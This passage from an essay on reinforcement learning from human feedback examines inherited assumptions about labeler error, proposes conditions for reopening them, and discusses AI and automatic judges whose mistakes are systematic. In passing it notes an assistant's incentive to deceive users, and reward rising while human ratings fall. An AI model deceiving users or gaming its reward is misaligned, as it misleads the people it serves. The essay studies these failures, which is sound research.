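A team could use a sensitivity test to check whether the choice of formula matters in its own case. It would fit its reward model twice to the same comparisons, once with the usual formula and once with another plausible account of human error, and see which answers change rank. If few do, the choice between those two formulas probably doesn't matter much. Otherwise, the team can spend money on more careful judgments of the answers that moved. The test needs no new labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that both formulas ignore. To find one, the team needs some answers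 whose quality it can establish independently.

A further remedy is to state when someone should reopen an assumption. For early RLHF, such a list might have looked like this:

| Assumption | Reasonable when | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are random | Labelers can see the whole result and understand the task | Experts or better evidence contradict the labelers in a consistent direction |
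| One reward fits everyone | Labelers share a written definition of success | People disagree about what a good result is |
| Old judgments still apply | The system behaves much as it did when people judged it | Its behaviour changes, or people's ratings fall while the reward rises |
| The level of the reward doesn't matter | All runs have the same length, or each answer gets one reward | The agent can decide when to stop |

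Anyone moving the method from simulated robots to customers' requests would have met at least the second of these conditions, and probably the first. Christiano's 2015 essay on goal inference and the 2020 paper on summaries already contained some of the material for the list, but a team could adopt the method without reading either.

### The cost of looking back

A serious objection is that fields advance by simplifying, and a researcher who re-examined every inherited assumption would never finish anything. Lambert and his co-authors list ten premises for RLHF alone, and testing just one with real labelers can require new judgments and several training runs. Chan spent about nineteen months on a very small model of one human limitation, and he believes nobody in AI safety has really built on that work. Meanwhile, the cruder method produced assistants that people wanted to use. DPO, too,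 was attractive because it removed parts of the procedure.

The objection is right that full tests take a lot of work, but most of the losses described here could have been prevented with far less. Researchers can note in one sentence that a formula has no term for systematic mistakes, and in another that a previous version allowed for random answers. The full tests can wait until a condition for reopening the assumption applies. Such conditions also give researchers a reason to leave some assumptions alone. For example, few teams that train language models on whole answers need to worry about discounting within a clip.

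A list of conditions can include only the failures its writers can imagine. Teams under pressure to release a product may also decide that a condition doesn't apply. A written condition would have given OpenAI's testers a stronger case against the GPT-4o update, but only if someone had the authority to act on it.

### A new kind of judge

In 2025 and 2026, more training began to use feedback from AI systems or from automatic checks, such as running a program on a set of tests. This shift is a chance to see whether the old caveats get passed on when the method changes again. Automatic checks don't make random mistakes from tiredness or hitting the wrong key, so the 2017 allowance for random answers matters little for them. But if a set of tests misses a certain kind of bug, it misses it every time. The remaining errors are therefore mostly systematic, which is the kind early RLHF ignored.

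Some recent papers do include the warning, such as the 2026 study that separates a judge's bias from random noise and the survey that compares judges with and without a rubric. Such a comparison follows Ziegler and colleagues' advice about evaluation, whether or not that was the intent. However, papers about the weaknesses of AI judges are the most likely to include such caveats, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary development teams check.

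Laidlaw and colleagues know the older research well, which makes their sketch of how to bring assistance games to language models a harder test. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, the assistant would have to work out the task, and another model would judge whether it had succeeded. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would be told the task and fooling the user would earn no reward. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees.

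This would address the user seeing only part of what happened, but it moves the problem of systematic error to the simulated user and the judge. Laidlaw and his co-authors partly allow for errors in the simulated user by suggesting further training on real conversations. Their Minecraft results show why that could be important. They don't discuss what would happen if the judge made the same mistake as the assistant, which is quite possible if both are language models that have learned from similar text.
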